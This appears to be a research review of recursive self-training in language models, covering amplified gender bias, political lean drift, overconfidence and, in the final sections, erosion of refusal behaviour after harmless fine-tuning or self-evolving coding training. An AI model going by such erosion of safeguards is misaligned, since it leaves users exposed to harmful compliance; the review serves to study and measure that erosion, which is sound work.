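In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested whether gender bias grew in Qwen2.5 0.5B. They first trained the model on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. Then, in each of five rounds, the model wrote new biographies and trained on them. It wrote them either by continuing the first 30 tokens of human biographies or from three human examples. In some runs, each round continued from the latest weights, and in others, training restarted from earlier weights. A control model kept training on the human biographies.

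To measure bias, the researchers had the model choose between a person's real profession and a fixed alternative, such as nurse or physician. For each profession, they subtracted the accuracy on women's biographies from the accuracy on men's. They then took the root mean square of the 28 differences, which gives large gaps more weight. The table shows this combined gap in percentage points. The starting value was measured after the first training on human biographies.

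| Training data | Weights | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies | Carried over | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Continued biographies | Carried over | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continued biographies | Restarted | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Written from examples | Carried over | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
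| Written from examples | Restarted | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

Every model trained on synthetic biographies had a larger gap than the control in every round. Much of the increase came in the first round, and the gap did not grow consistently in later rounds. The evidence that synthetic text widened the gap is therefore stronger than the evidence that repeated rounds did.

In the fourth row, the gap returned almost to its starting level as the model deteriorated. Its score on MMLU, a four-option general knowledge test, fell from 42.1 to 24.6 per cent, which is no better than guessing. A model that is worse at distinguishing professions can have a smaller gender gap simply because it does worse on everyone.

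### Which professions changed

The change in the gap varied widely between professions. When the model continued biographies and kept its weights, the size of the gap grew for 20 professions, shrank for 7 and stayed at zero for photographers. Attorneys and nurses account for about two thirds of the increase in the summed squared gaps. The advantage for men grew from 20.5 to 49.0 points for attorneys, and the advantage for women grew from 8.8 to 42.8 points for nurses. The gap for rappers fell from 15.3 to 5.3 points, and the gap for surgeons almost disappeared.

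How the model wrote the biographies also mattered. The attorney gap ended at 0.2 points when the model wrote them from examples and kept its weights between rounds, and at 49.7 points when it restarted each round.

Other measures give weaker support. The gap between how well the model predicts men's and women's biographies grew, but it grew almost as much in the human-only control. On CrowS-Pairs, which compares stereotyped sentences with similar alternatives, the model that continued biographies and kept its weights favoured the stereotype 57.8 per cent of the time at the start and 55.6 per cent at the end. Its bias score on another test, SoFA, doubled, but the human-only results don't include either test.

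Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness declines before general performance does. They cite falling perplexity as a sign that the model was still improving, but they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, and synthetic text is often easier to predict. The human-only control is a better comparison. After four more rounds, it scored 34.6 per cent on MMLU, and the model that continued biographies and kept its weights scored 33.8. The two had lost almost the same amount of general ability, but the gender gap was 12.6 points for the control and 20.4 for the other model.

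### Political tweets

Repeated training doesn't always amplify a bias. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) followed political lean over 20 generations of models trained on tweets by US senators. For each generation, they fine-tuned a fresh model of 1 to 2 billion parameters on a growing pool of human and synthetic tweets. They varied the share of left-wing tweets in the human data from 0 to 100 per cent.

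Strong leanings, whether left-wing or right-wing, became weaker. A moderate left-wing lean became stronger, and a moderate right-wing lean reversed. Neutral tweets gradually replaced extreme ones.

A single pull towards a point slightly left of centre could explain all of these results. Suppose lean runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and training halves the distance to −0.2. A lean of −1 then moves to −0.6 and a lean of 1 moves to 0.4, so both weaken. A lean of −0.1 strengthens to −0.15, while a lean of 0.1 crosses to the left, at −0.05. Amplification in one dataset therefore does not reliably predict what the same loop would do to another.

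### More confidence without more knowledge

Training on its own answers can also make a model overconfident. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Qwen3 1.7B answer 3,000 general knowledge questions and train on its unfiltered answers for five rounds. Accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test hardly changed, going from 57.3 to 56.7 per cent. The researchers had adjusted the starting model's confidence to match its accuracy, but the same adjustment left the final model overconfident by about five points. Among the fifth of answers the model was most confident about, accuracy fell from 86.7 to 80.0 per cent.

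Most of the increase in confidence came from the training procedure. If a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution, the average update is zero:

E[∇ log π(y | x)] = Σ_y π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y | x) = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to 1. The standard loop departed from this by fitting each answer twice and by cutting off improbable tokens during sampling. Entropy per token then fell from 0.293 to 0.117 between the first and fifth sets of generated answers. In a single run without either departure, it stayed at about 0.29. This result concerns confidence rather than refusals, but it shows that a change that builds up over the rounds can come from an avoidable training choice.

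### Telling the loop from ordinary fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when a model isn't repeatedly trained on its own outputs. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 400 conversations removed safety behaviour that Llama 3 8B had learned in earlier training, even when all the conversations were harmless. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes a similar loss after harmless reasoning training. Including as few as 50 safety examples in the training data brought the success rate of harmful requests back down.

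A steady decline in safety during self-training is weak evidence that training a model on its own outputs is the cause, because long training on ordinary coding tasks without any safety examples might produce the same decline. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding tasks and learns to solve them. The share of safe answers to harmful requests gradually fell over 200 steps. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports that refusal rates in three model families fell from 96–99 per cent to 70–75 per cent over 500 steps of self-training, with most of the loss in the first 200.

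A cleaner experiment would train three copies of a model with the same prompts, training method and number of updates. The first would train on human-written answers, the second on new answers from the original model in every round, and the third on its own latest answers. If refusals fell at the same rate in all three, the cause would be ordinary fine-tuning. If they fell more in the second and third copies than in the first, the synthetic text would be responsible. Any further drop in the third copy compared with the second would be due to feedback from the loop.

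The researchers would also need to compare every round with the original model. With 440 test requests and a compliance rate of about 30 per cent, the standard error is roughly two percentage points. If compliance rose by one point per round, each increase could go undetected in a comparison with the previous round, but compliance would be 20 points higher after 20 rounds.
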